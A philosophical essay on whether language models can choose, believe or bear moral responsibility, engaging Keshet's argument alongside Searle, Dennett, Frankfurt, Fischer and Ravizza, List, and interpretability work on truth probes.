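An agent that refuses to join an attack may be acting on a preference of its own or on one that belongs to the character it plays. Either way, we can ask whether it is answerable for the refusal. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet argues that no system built on the transformer is morally answerable for anything it does. He reaches this conclusion from four premises:

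1. Only an agent that bears commitments can have moral responsibility.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to treat its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to treat their actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
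5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, so beliefs and perceptions have it as well as intentions. When a woman sees a dog in a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog regardless of how anyone else interprets it. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer that displays 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If the displayed temperature is wrong, Keshet says, the thermometer is malfunctioning but not mistaken.

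His example of a commitment is a promise. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what she has promised, can tell later whether she kept it, and can stand by it or take it back.

Keshet's conclusion is about responsibility, while the paper's title is about choosing. The conclusion supports the title only if anything that can choose can also bear moral responsibility, which is hard to believe. A three-year-old can choose an ice cream, and List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks that great apes plausibly choose freely although they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. So Keshet could be right about responsibility even if language models make choices.

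The premise about commitments needs a small change. A father who forgets to lock the medicine cabinet expresses no commitment by forgetting, but we still blame him. Keshet could reply that the father can have commitments, including one to keep his children safe, and that he failed to live up to it. With that change, the premise is plausible. The conclusion follows from the other three premises without the one about free will. Most of the dispute is therefore about intentionality and ownership.

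### The Chinese room

Keshet bases the claim that models lack intrinsic intentionality partly on an argument that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines being locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe as a reply, and passes it back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer following the same rules does only what he does, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

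The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. The room as a whole may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a person understands English although none of her neurons does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that if the system inside Searle understood Chinese, he would too. But suppose someone asks him in Chinese where he grew up, and the rules produce the reply "Harbin". Searle grew up in the United States, so the reply does not express his beliefs. Although he does not understand it, the process he is carrying out may still involve beliefs and understanding that are not his.

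Another reply is to put the computer in a robot, whose cameras and arms would connect its symbols to objects in the world. Searle answered that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room, and the man inside would not know where they came from. A third reply imagines a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle held that the program would not understand Chinese either, because a simulation copies the pattern of a brain's activity without the physical powers that produce understanding. He left it to science to identify those powers, so his view gives no way to check whether a particular machine has them.

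The argument still applies to neural networks, even though they learn their weights. A patient man could work through a transformer's multiplications with pencil and paper and understand nothing of the text. However, the argument depends on the intuition that the room contains no understanding apart from the man's, and people who think the whole system might understand do not share that intuition. Like Block's machine, the argument is a good reason not to infer understanding from sensible replies alone, but it does not establish that no program could understand.

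### Whether a model's states are about anything

Keshet also relies on the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in 1990 and which asks how a system's symbols could have a meaning that does not come from human interpreters. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière explain it with Harnad's example of someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The dictionary defines each word with other Chinese words, so the learner can never connect any of them to things in the world. Harnad aimed the problem only at systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought that combining them with neural networks could solve it.

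Keshet thinks language models are in the same position as the learner with the dictionary. They relate tokens to other tokens, and he says nothing could make the tokens' meanings intrinsic without sensory or other experience of the world. He extends this to models that also process images or sound. Such models often make false statements about their input because the text dominates, and he takes this as a sign that their words are still poorly connected to the world.

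Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensory input is the wrong requirement for a network's states to be about the world. They imagine recording everything people see, hear and do over their lives, then training a network to predict how the recordings continue. The network would connect the word "dog" with the sight and sound of dogs. But it would still only be predicting records of people's contact with the world, so these connections alone would not make its states about dogs.

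Instead, they propose two conditions, taken from mainstream theories of how mental states represent things:

- The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
- Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system to succeed.

Indirect information can be enough for the first condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others. A model trained on human writing also gets its information from other people. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly says that if models' states refer to things at all, they do so because people's use of words leaves patterns in language that training turns into stable numerical relations.

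The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and a prediction can be right even when the text is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on post-training, in which people rank answers partly by whether they are true. If the model's answer is that the capital of Australia is Canberra, its success depends on a fact about Australia. Training then strengthens whatever internal states help the model get such facts right.

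One weakness is that raters reward answers they believe, which may be false. If they all thought Australia's capital was Sydney, training would favour "Sydney", and the states it selects might then have the function of tracking the raters' opinions. This is less of a problem where a program can check the answer, as in much of the mathematics and coding that developers now use in post-training.

On this account, a model's mistakes are not evidence that its states represent nothing. Prey animals often flee from predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them less harm than a missed attack. They still represent predators when they do this, but wrongly. So the false image descriptions that Keshet cites are compatible with grounding.

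In response to a later summary by Coelho Mollo and Millière, a reader, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers so that those states guide successful behaviour. If tuning is enough, even a controller has states that are about something. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects the whole approach. He holds that grounding is something organisms achieve by encountering a world that matters to them, and that language cannot create this connection. Like the argument from life, his view makes it very hard for any present machine to qualify.

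Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that grounded models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what value grounding has without understanding, and whether models could be just as successful without grounding. Keshet could make the same point, because he defines intrinsic intentionality by two features, and a state can have one without the other. The first is that the state is about something without the help of interpreters, and the second is that it is meaningful for the system itself. If the case for grounding succeeds, some models have the first feature, unlike a thermometer, but they may still lack the second.

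It is unclear what "meaningful for the system" adds. If it means conscious experience, Keshet needs to show that models are not conscious, and facts about tokens and probabilities don't show that. If it means the system can use the state to draw inferences, notice errors and correct them, researchers can test for it, and the answer may differ from model to model.

Keshet's reply to functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what causes them and what they cause, has the same gap. He says matching a person's input and output does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. Most functionalists would agree, because they also care about the processes in between. Block's machine could match a person's conversation, but its internal organisation would be nothing like the person's. To refute functionalism, Keshet would have to show that a system with the right internal organisation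 could still have states that mean nothing to it, and he only asserts this.

### Treating an action as one's own

Keshet says that transformers have no unified point of view from which they could endorse or disavow an output, and that there is no evidence that they attribute actions to themselves. To judge the second claim, we need to know what such evidence would look like.

The sentence "I take full responsibility" in a model's output provides very little evidence that the model chose its earlier words, because its training text contains many apologies. Better evidence would be behaviour that depends on whether the model produced the earlier text. Operators can insert a sentence into a conversation and mark it as the model's own reply. If the model's replies defend any inserted promise just as they defend promises it generated, they depend on the label rather than on whether the model wrote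 the promise.

The transformer's design makes this test hard to pass. A network's activations depend on the tokens in the text, so they are the same whether the sampler drew a token or an operator inserted it. The network can still compute how likely it would have been to write a reply, and so recognise one as out of character, but it has no separate record of having produced it. A person usually remembers making a promise, though in Johansson and Hall's experiment most people defended a choice of photograph they had never made.

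Ownership also requires that a commitment have some effect later. Keshet points out that a model may write in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, "without any capacity to reconcile these outputs". He is replying to the objection that models produce sophisticated moral arguments, and he holds that a model can do this without taking a stance on the arguments or treating them as binding.

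Researchers can test whether a model can reconcile two conflicting statements. They could put both in one conversation, point out the conflict, and see whether the model finds a position that it then applies to new cases. They would also have to claim conflicts between statements that are consistent. If the model changes its position just as readily in those cases, it is responding to the challenge rather than reconciling the statements.

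Keshet's point is stronger across separate conversations. Unless software stores notes, none of the model's output to one user reaches the next, and the same weights may be generating incompatible promises to thousands of people at once. If anything here holds commitments, it is more likely the character in a single conversation, or a larger system with a memory, than the network.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a different view, on which commitments are social statuses that depend on people assessing one another and holding one another to account. A woman who promises to return a friend's book is committed because he can complain if she doesn't, just as she could complain if he broke a promise to her. This view does not start from what a system's states mean to it. A user can hold a chatbot to its word during a conversation, but the chatbot has little standing to hold the user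 to her word and loses nothing if she is disappointed. This asymmetry is a good reason to doubt that chatbots bear full commitments, but it does not depend on how they pick tokens.

### What a random draw can and cannot add

Keshet is right that a random draw does not make the result anyone's own. If a fault in a woman's nerves made her arm jerk at random, the jerks would be unpredictable, but they wouldn't be her actions. Similarly, drawing tokens at random lets a model produce different outputs without giving it any control over which one comes out.

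But this shows only that the draw is not a choice. The process that fixes the probabilities could still be one. Suppose a man rejects eight of the ten films at a cinema and tosses a coin between the other two. He still chose to leave out the eight. Similarly, a random draw could settle which of two good moves Leela's network played in Cruz's puzzles, but the network had already excluded the blunders, partly by looking ahead.

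For many prompts the draw hardly matters. If a model assigns a total probability of 99.9% to openings that lead to a refusal, the draw will produce a different opening only about once in 1,000 runs. An operator can also remove the draw by setting the temperature to zero, and neither Keshet nor his critics would say that this makes the model a responsible agent. His conclusion therefore does not depend on the draw.

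Keshet contrasts drawing from a learned distribution with a process in which the system "deliberates, evaluates alternatives, or commits to a particular outcome". But a system could do both, by evaluating the alternatives first and expressing the result as probabilities. To rule this out, he needs evidence about what happens in the forward pass. Concluding that no evaluation occurs because the forward pass can be described as a statistical mapping is the redescription fallacy.

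He also says that training never involves sampling, so models learn without generating text of their own. This is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how the model writes several replies to each prompt, people rank them, and the developers use the rankings to train a second model that scores further replies. The developers then adjust the first model's weights in response to those scores. The final probabilities therefore depend partly on how people judged the model's earlier outputs. Butlin's case for counting such models as agents rests on this kind of feedback.

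Keshet's description of reasoning models is right for some systems, which generate several answers and return the most frequent one. If seven out of ten answers are "85", the software counts them and prints "85" without assessing reasons at this step. But his description does not fit a model that compares two options in a single chain of thought and changes its answer when researchers alter the comparison.

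Random draws need not prevent deliberation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested in 1978 that chance might influence which considerations occur to a person, who then evaluates them. A woman deciding on a job might think of the long commute because a train passes her window, but she can still judge how much the commute matters. Sampling could play a similar part in a chain of thought, provided that later passes through the network evaluate what the earlier draws produced.

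### Whether fixed weights leave an alternative

The opposite worry arises at temperature zero. With the weights and prompt fixed, the model gives the same answer every time we run it, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. If no other answer was possible, the model seems to have had nothing to choose.

The same worry applies to people if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists hold that people could still have free will. List cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Keshet says his account is compatible with this view, since free will in his sense requires acting for reasons and owning one's actions, not an undetermined future. But he also defines free will as a capacity to determine one's actions in a way "not reducible to external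 causation alone", and he doesn't explain how to reconcile the two statements.

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a counterexample to the principle that people are responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In one common version, Jones is deciding how to vote. Black, who wants him to vote for the mayor, has secretly installed a device in Jones's brain. If Jones is about to decide to vote for anyone else, the device will make him vote for the mayor. But Jones decides to vote for the mayor for his own reasons, and the device does nothing. He could not have voted differently, yet he seems fully responsible.

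Critics, including Robert Kane and David Widerker, ask how the device predicts what Jones will decide. If an earlier sign guarantees his decision, the decision is determined, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Defenders of Frankfurt have designed more elaborate cases to avoid this dilemma, and philosophers still disagree about whether any succeed.

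An operator could build something like Black's device for a language model. Suppose she wants the model to refuse requests for fraudulent emails. She uses a probe to detect when it is about to comply, and her software then adds the vector for refusal. A user asks for such an email, and the model refuses without the software intervening. The software made compliance impossible, but it does not explain why the model refused. If the refusal is not a choice, that must be because of what happened in the network, not because the model had no alternative.

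Black's device rules out Jones's alternatives without causing his vote, whereas the weights and prompt of a model at temperature zero rule out other answers by causing the one it gives. Someone who believes that nothing can be the author of a fully determined act can therefore accept Frankfurt's verdict on Jones and still deny that the model chose. But if determinism is true, that person must also deny that people choose.

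### Responding to reasons

If alternatives are unnecessary, something else has to distinguish Jones's vote from a seizure. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed an influential answer in 1998, which they called guidance control. An agent has guidance control when the process that actually produces the action responds to reasons and is the agent's own.

We test whether a process responds to reasons by keeping it the same, ignoring devices like Black's, and asking what it would do if the reasons were different. For example, we ask whether Jones would have voted for someone else if he had learned that the mayor took bribes. Fischer and Ravizza require the agent to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense. A woman who would cancel a picnic because of drizzle but not because of a thunderstorm fails this requirement. For acting on reasons, they require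 only that the same process would lead the agent to act differently in at least one case where there was sufficient reason to, so that weak-willed people still count as responsible.

This test works even at temperature zero, because it varies the reasons, not the random draw. For example, a user might ask a model to translate a letter. In a second run, the letter contains a threat to the recipient, and the user says he plans to send it. In a third, the letter contains the same threat, but the user is a police officer who needs to know what it says. A model that translated the letter in the first and third runs but not the second would show an intelligible pattern, even though its answer to each exact prompt was fixed.

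Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, used a related method on four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the temperature set to zero. The models had to decide whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger or two pedestrians, and to rate each outcome from −100 to +100. Porter then made the passenger the model's "mother" and gradually raised the number of pedestrians to see when the decision changed. Porter concluded that the models can deliberate and adjust their choices to new information, and so have features of compatibilist free will.

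The test does not support so strong a conclusion. The hypothesis would have failed if the models' decisions had stayed the same whatever changed, but even a thermostat's output varies with its input. The prompt also instructed the models to assign values and choose by them, which partly explains the appearance of deliberation. A better test would also include changes that should not affect the decision, such as the order of the options or the colour of the car, and would combine moral considerations in ways unlikely to appear in the models' training data.

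In both models Shkolnikov tested, Amy's knowledge of the secret tip affected the answer much more when "yes" meant admitting it than when "no" did. Fischer and Ravizza would expect a reason to influence the answer more consistently. These two models seem to have responded to the consideration unevenly, though their answers came from single-token probabilities and other models may do better.

Keshet replies to compatibilists that transformers do not evaluate reasons or recognise them as reasons, because "statistical correlations" govern their behaviour. But a system might respond to reasons through learned correlations, much as people do through neurons. Whether a model responds to reasons in Fischer and Ravizza's sense depends on how its behaviour varies across cases. Keshet's stricter requirement, that the model recognise a reason as a reason, would need a separate test.

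His argument about ownership is stronger. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) summarises Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition as requiring agents to understand and accept the mechanisms behind their moral decisions. In their account, people usually meet this condition as they grow up and come to see themselves as fair targets for praise and blame. If a surgeon secretly implanted a new way of reasoning in someone, it might respond well to reasons without being that person's own. A language model could likewise pass every test of responsiveness to reasons and still fail the ownership condition.

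### Alternatives at the level of agency

List thinks that compatibilists should not give up alternatives. He says that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It is an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative courses of action to choose from.
- Its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

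Frankfurt and his followers often cite cases in which people seem unable to do otherwise. Martin Luther supposedly told the authorities, "Here I stand; I can do no other." List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values. A person can also be predictable and still have a choice. List's friends know he avoids alcohol and can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but the order is still up to him.

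To reconcile alternative actions with determinism, List distinguishes two levels of description. A micro-level description covers every detail of a system, such as the operations in a computer's circuits, while a macro-level description covers only what the system believes, wants and can do. Many different micro-states fit the same macro-state and may lead to different actions. So several actions may be possible given the macro-state, even if only one is possible given the micro-state. List holds that free will depends on possibility at the macro-level.

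For example, suppose a model at temperature zero has information about two cheap restaurants near a station. Asked "Where can I eat cheaply near the station?", it recommends the noodle bar. Asked "Any cheap food by the station?", it recommends the bakery. The exact prompt and weights determine each answer, but both prompts fit the description "a user wants a cheap meal near the station", and that description alone doesn't determine which restaurant the model recommends.

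The same reasoning applies to dice. Even if physics fixes how a die will land, the die could land on any number given only that someone threw it, but it doesn't choose one. In the restaurant example, too, the answer depended on how the example happened to be worded. Having alternatives at the macro-level is therefore not enough for choice, and whether something chooses depends mostly on the condition about what makes the difference.

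List explains that condition with two hypothetical questions. His intention to vote "yes" causes him to raise his arm if he would not have raised it without the intention, and would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. Researchers could apply this test to a model that refuses to write a fraudulent email. They would remove the model's representation of the request as harmful and see whether it complied. They would then keep the representation, change the wording of the request, and check that the model still refused. If trivial changes of wording reversed the refusal, the representation would not be its cause by List's test.

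List thinks we should attribute free will to a system only when viewing it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour clearly better than any other description. He denies it to a thermostat and to a chess computer, because we can describe the computer as a machine that turns each position into the next according to a fixed rule. If a system is so complex that no such description is practical, he thinks the case for free will may be as good as it is for people. He does not say whether any current system has free will.

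List's verdict that the chess computer does not choose is doubtful. Its fixed rule is to play the highest-scoring move, and List admits in a footnote that someone could object that a rule stated in terms of the scores does not really eliminate the choice. The computer also compares moves, and its programmers can see it doing so. If we deny that it chooses because we understand it so well, then better research into language models could lead us to deny that they choose, even if nothing they do has changed. List can answer that a good explanation is only evidence of agency and does not create it, but then the chess computer's simplicity alone cannot show that it does not choose.

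## When it is true to say that a system believes, wants or chooses

List's answer leaves open whether a good explanation of a system as an agent is only evidence that it is one, or whether being an agent just means being well explained in that way. Philosophers disagree about this for all intentional vocabulary, the words that describe a system by what it believes, wants or chooses. Suppose a chat model recommends the train over the car, and someone says it chose the train because it believed the train was cheaper. On some theories, this is true if such descriptions reliably predict what the model does. On others, it is true only if the network has an internal state that represents the train as cheaper and that state helped produce the recommendation. Some philosophers think the statement is useful but not literally true.

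### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways in which someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move:

- **The physical stance:** trace the electrical signals through the machine using the laws of physics. This works in principle, but no one could finish the calculation during a game.
- **The design stance:** read the program and follow its instructions, assuming that the machine works as designed.
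- **The intentional stance:** treat the computer as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win, and work out the best move for such a player.

The intentional stance is the riskiest, because it fails if the machine breaks down and also if the program plays badly. But Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent had to ask what a good player would do.

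At that time Dennett claimed only that people could predict the computer's moves by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really had them. In *True Believers* (1981), he goes further and holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Whether the strategy works is an objective matter, so whether the system has beliefs is too.

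To use the strategy on a chat assistant, we treat it as knowing widely published facts and what the user has typed, and as wanting to give a useful answer within its developers' rules. We can then predict that someone who asks in French where to buy a cheap bicycle will get an answer in French about shops. When predictions fail, as they did with models that wrongly answered the question about the kilogram of feathers, we lower our estimate of the system's rationality. On Dennett's theory, a current chat model therefore has many beliefs and desires, but it is less clear what they are on topics where its answers change with the wording of the question.

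Critics say this makes belief far too common. Dennett applies the stance to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". For the simplest cases, he answers that the stance must help us predict something we could not easily have predicted without it. Saying that a lectern believes it is in the best place in the world and wants to stay there doesn't help, because we already knew it wouldn't move.

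This answer does not deal with Block's lookup table. If such a table existed, treating it as a believer might be the only practical way to predict its replies. A defender of the stance must either accept that the table has beliefs or add a condition about how a believer works internally.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact account of what the stance detects. He imagines a picture of 900 dots showing five black bars on a white background, with some dots changed at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and listing the wrong dots can take fewer. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

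Information theory tells us how much the list of errors costs. If each dot is wrong with probability p, the best possible code needs on average about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

Recording which dots are wrong takes 73 bits if 1% of them are wrong and 730 bits if 25% are. If half are wrong, it takes all 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing and no pattern is left. A description can therefore be wrong about a quarter of the dots and still pick out a real pattern.

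Two people can also find different patterns in the same dots. One might use a simple pattern and accept many errors, while the other uses a complicated pattern with few errors. If both can make money betting on the next dot, Dennett sees no need to say that only one pattern is real. Similarly, two sets of beliefs might fit the same system about equally well.

One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a square with exactly three will be on, and every other square will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly. The grid can also contain a computer that plays chess. Someone who realises this can predict what the grid will do by looking for White's best move, instead of following trillions of squares through a few hundred thousand steps.

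The player in the grid is still real even though the rule about neighbours predicts everything. In the same way, someone could calculate each of a language model's token probabilities by multiplying matrices, and it might still be true that the model wants to avoid helping with fraud. That depends on whether this description predicts many of its replies from a few facts. Thermostats are poor examples of believers by the same test, because "it believes the room is cold" is no shorter than "its switch closes below 19°C" and predicts nothing more.

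### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was happy to say that thermostats have beliefs. In his 1979 paper *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he distinguished two conditions:

- Ascribing a belief to a machine is **legitimate** if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person.
- It is **useful** if it helps us to understand how the machine is organised, to predict what it will do, or to repair or improve it.

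McCarthy allowed a thermostat three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or about right. It has no beliefs about the weather or about its own beliefs. He thought it legitimate to ascribe the three beliefs but hardly useful, because we understand thermostats well without them. We often know too little about a complicated program's exact state to describe it without ascribing beliefs.

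His condition of legitimacy gives a practical test for language models. If we say that a person believes the meeting is on Tuesday, we expect her to put Tuesday in the invitation, count the remaining days correctly and object when someone says Wednesday. If a model does all this, we can legitimately say that it has the same belief. If it writes "Tuesday" in the invitation but agrees with whoever says Wednesday, saying that it has the belief would mislead us. A model may therefore meet the condition for some beliefs and not for others.

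Searle objected in 1980 that a science of the mind should explain why people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that McCarthy's view removes this difference. A passage in McCarthy's *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) suggests a reply. He says that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is unfair to reject them because we cannot say whether they apply in every imaginable situation. Similarly, mountains exist even though we cannot say exactly where one begins.

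This reply explains why there might be no sharp boundary between believers and other things, but not what a person has that a thermostat lacks.

### Representations inside the network

One answer is that people have internal states of the right kind. Representationalists, including Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a system believes something only if one of its internal states represents it and plays the right part in producing behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions for representation from different philosophical theories and argue that language models meet all of them:

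- **Information:** the states carry information about the world. Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2024 that probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 models.
- **Causal effect:** the states influence what the system does, as when researchers changed the encoded board in Othello-GPT.
- **Reasoning:** the system uses the states in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
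- **Structure:** relations between the states mirror relations between the things they represent, like distances on a map.
- **Selection:** evolution or training favoured the states because of what they do, as Coelho Mollo and Millière also require.

One of their examples for the condition about reasoning is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. After much more training, it solved the new ones too, using a general method of placing the numbers on a circle and combining rotations.

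Some of the evidence about structure comes from an experiment by Patel and Pavlick on GPT-3, a model trained only on text. They showed it grids of 0s with a single 1, along with examples that named the position of the 1. After seeing examples for only some directions, GPT-3 could name the others. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the grids so that the direction words no longer had their usual meanings. GPT-3 had evidently learned how directions relate to one another, not just separate facts about each word.

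These are good reasons to think that networks can represent things. However, the evidence for different conditions comes from different networks, including some that learned only a game or a type of sum. It does not establish that any single state in a chat assistant meets all five conditions.

Beliefs and desires also have to guide action in a stable way, and Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that language models do this. They cite a study by Mei and colleagues of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. An earlier version of ChatGPT offered more if it had already played as the recipient. This suggests a strategy that takes the other player into account, though the model could also have learned the pattern from accounts of people playing.

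They think the most serious problem is that small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or perhaps one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the answers, and the model sometimes says things it does not believe. The second reply needs evidence of the model's beliefs that is independent of what it says.

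### Looking for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set out in 2024 what such evidence would have to look like. As Millière and Buckner explain, an internal state has to meet four conditions to count as a belief-like representation:

- **Accuracy:** it should generally track the truth. The state for "true" should go with "Canberra is the capital of Australia" more often than with "Sydney is the capital of Australia".
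- **Coherence:** it should respect logic and meaning. A model that treats a statement as true should treat its negation as false.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as geography and medicine.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the state to produce its outputs.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular methods of finding a representation of truth and found that they failed on negation. Probes that had learned to separate true from false statements were right less than half the time on the negations of those statements. This is worse than guessing, so what the probes had learned tended to produce wrong answers when the word "not" appeared.

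Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation later in 2024. They found two directions in the activations that separate true statements from false ones. The general direction works whether or not a statement contains a negation, while the other reverses for negated statements. Both work for statements without a negation, so a probe trained only on those may rely on both. The table shows an invented probe that gives the general direction a weight of 0.4 and the reversing one a weight of 0.6.

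| Statement | General direction | Reversing direction | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital (true) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sydney is the capital (false) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sydney is not the capital (true) | +1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Canberra is not the capital (false) | −1 | +1 | +0.2 |

A positive score means "true", so the probe gets both ordinary statements right and both negated ones wrong. Training the probe on both kinds of statement lets it use the general direction. Bürger and colleagues used a method based on this finding to separate true from false factual statements with 94% accuracy.

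The failure on negation was therefore at least partly a failure of the probes. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that changing activations along a truth direction could make models treat false statements as true, which is some evidence that models use these representations. But simple facts are an easy case, and a representation that works for capital cities may not work for disputed claims or for what a model would have to believe about a user.

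It is also hard to measure how strongly a model believes something. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Keeling and Street that all three main methods are unreliable. If a researcher asks the model how confident it is, the answer is more sampled text. If the researcher counts how often the model gives the same answer, the count depends on the temperature, which the user can change. Token probabilities measure how likely a word is to come next, not how likely the model takes a claim to be true. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might begin its reply with "Canberra" 30% of the time, "It" 50% of the time and "The" 20% of the time, but name Canberra in every case, so the 30% would not measure its confidence that Canberra is the capital.

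People might fail tests of this kind too. We contradict ourselves, and nobody knows whether one method could read a person's beliefs about faces, arithmetic and train times from their brain. Dennett makes a similar point against Fodor, who expected the pattern in our behaviour to match a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replies that very many small causes, none of which resembles a belief, could together produce an orderly pattern of behaviour.

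Goldstein and Levinstein can answer that their conditions come in degrees, so occasional contradictions do not disqualify anyone. They accept that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some conditions slightly, and think language models meet them much better. The four conditions for belief are also standards for measurement, so failing them may mean only that researchers have not found the right state yet. This is a reasonable defence of using the conditions to look for beliefs. But if we are certain that people have beliefs before anyone has found the matching states in their brains, finding such states cannot be our only reason for saying that something believes.

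### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever, who take it literally when people say that a chat model answered a question, reject the idea that we must first agree on a theory of belief. They argue step by step from answering to other mental states:

1. The model answered the question.
2. Answering a question normally involves knowing something about the subject.
3. Knowing something involves believing it.
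4. Answering is an action, and actions involve intentions.
5. So the model has knowledge, beliefs and intentions.

The same reasoning extends to desires, because intentions make little sense without them. Cappelen and Dever conclude that sophisticated language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They reach this conclusion without looking inside the network, because they take our everyday judgements about who has answered a question to be generally reliable.

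That reliability comes from experience with people and may not carry over to machines. A birdwatcher may be excellent at recognising ducks on a lake where every duck is real, but we can infer little from her record about how she will do once hunters have put out decoys. We also use "answer" loosely, as when someone says that a calculator gave the wrong answer. If a calculator can answer without intending anything, the fourth step fails.

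Cappelen and Dever can reply that we need a specific reason to treat a chat model as a decoy. "It only predicts tokens" is not such a reason, because it commits the redescription fallacy. They can also point out that a chat model, unlike a calculator, can explain its answer, notice that the user has misunderstood it, and suggest a better question. These further abilities make it more plausible that the model answers in the full sense, but we then have to ask how the model produces them too.

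Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, accepts much of what Cappelen and Dever observe but reaches a different conclusion. When a model replies that the capital of France is Paris, the user can draw inferences from the reply, challenge it and get a correction. Leighton counts this as taking part in language, although he thinks the model has no beliefs or intentions. He points out that we understand a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a biscuit, even though she cannot yet have the complicated intentions that some theories of meaning require.

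Leighton's examples weaken the inference that a speaker must have one demanding kind of intention, which involves wanting the listener to recognise what the speaker intends. They do not show that speech can occur without any beliefs or desires, since the child wants the biscuit. Leighton also assumes from the start that models have no beliefs, so his conclusion would not persuade Cappelen and Dever.

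### Caution, pretence and a new concept

Shanahan made an early case for caution about such words in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He holds that prompting a model is really asking which word is likely to come next. He accepted words such as "believes" as convenient shorthand, but warned that people can easily forget it is shorthand when they talk about language models. He argued that a system can believe something in the full sense only if it can check its beliefs against the world and revise them.

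The philosopher Grace Helton defends a similar requirement, that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model's answers change when the prompt contains new information, even though its weights stay fixed. The model loses the information when the conversation ends, but people forget things too.

Shanahan could say that a sentence in a prompt is only more text, and that a model that accepts whatever the user types is not responding to evidence. That was a fair description of many chat models in 2022. It is less accurate for a system that can run a program, find that its prediction was wrong and change its answer. His caution is still useful, but it applies more strongly to a base model than to a model with tools.

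Fictionalists would let people keep saying that models believe things, provided the speakers understand that they are pretending. We say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street because this is true in the stories. If a chat model plays a character, "the assistant believes that Paris is in France" could similarly be true of the character without being true of the network.

But treating an assistant as a believer helps us predict thousands of its replies, whereas reading about Holmes does not help us predict what happens in the real Baker Street. Fictionalists can point to pretences that do help us predict things, such as economic models in which every trader is perfectly rational. These succeed because real traders are somewhat like the imaginary ones. A fictionalist about language models should therefore say what in the real system resembles belief, and the resemblance may be close enough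 for it to count as belief.

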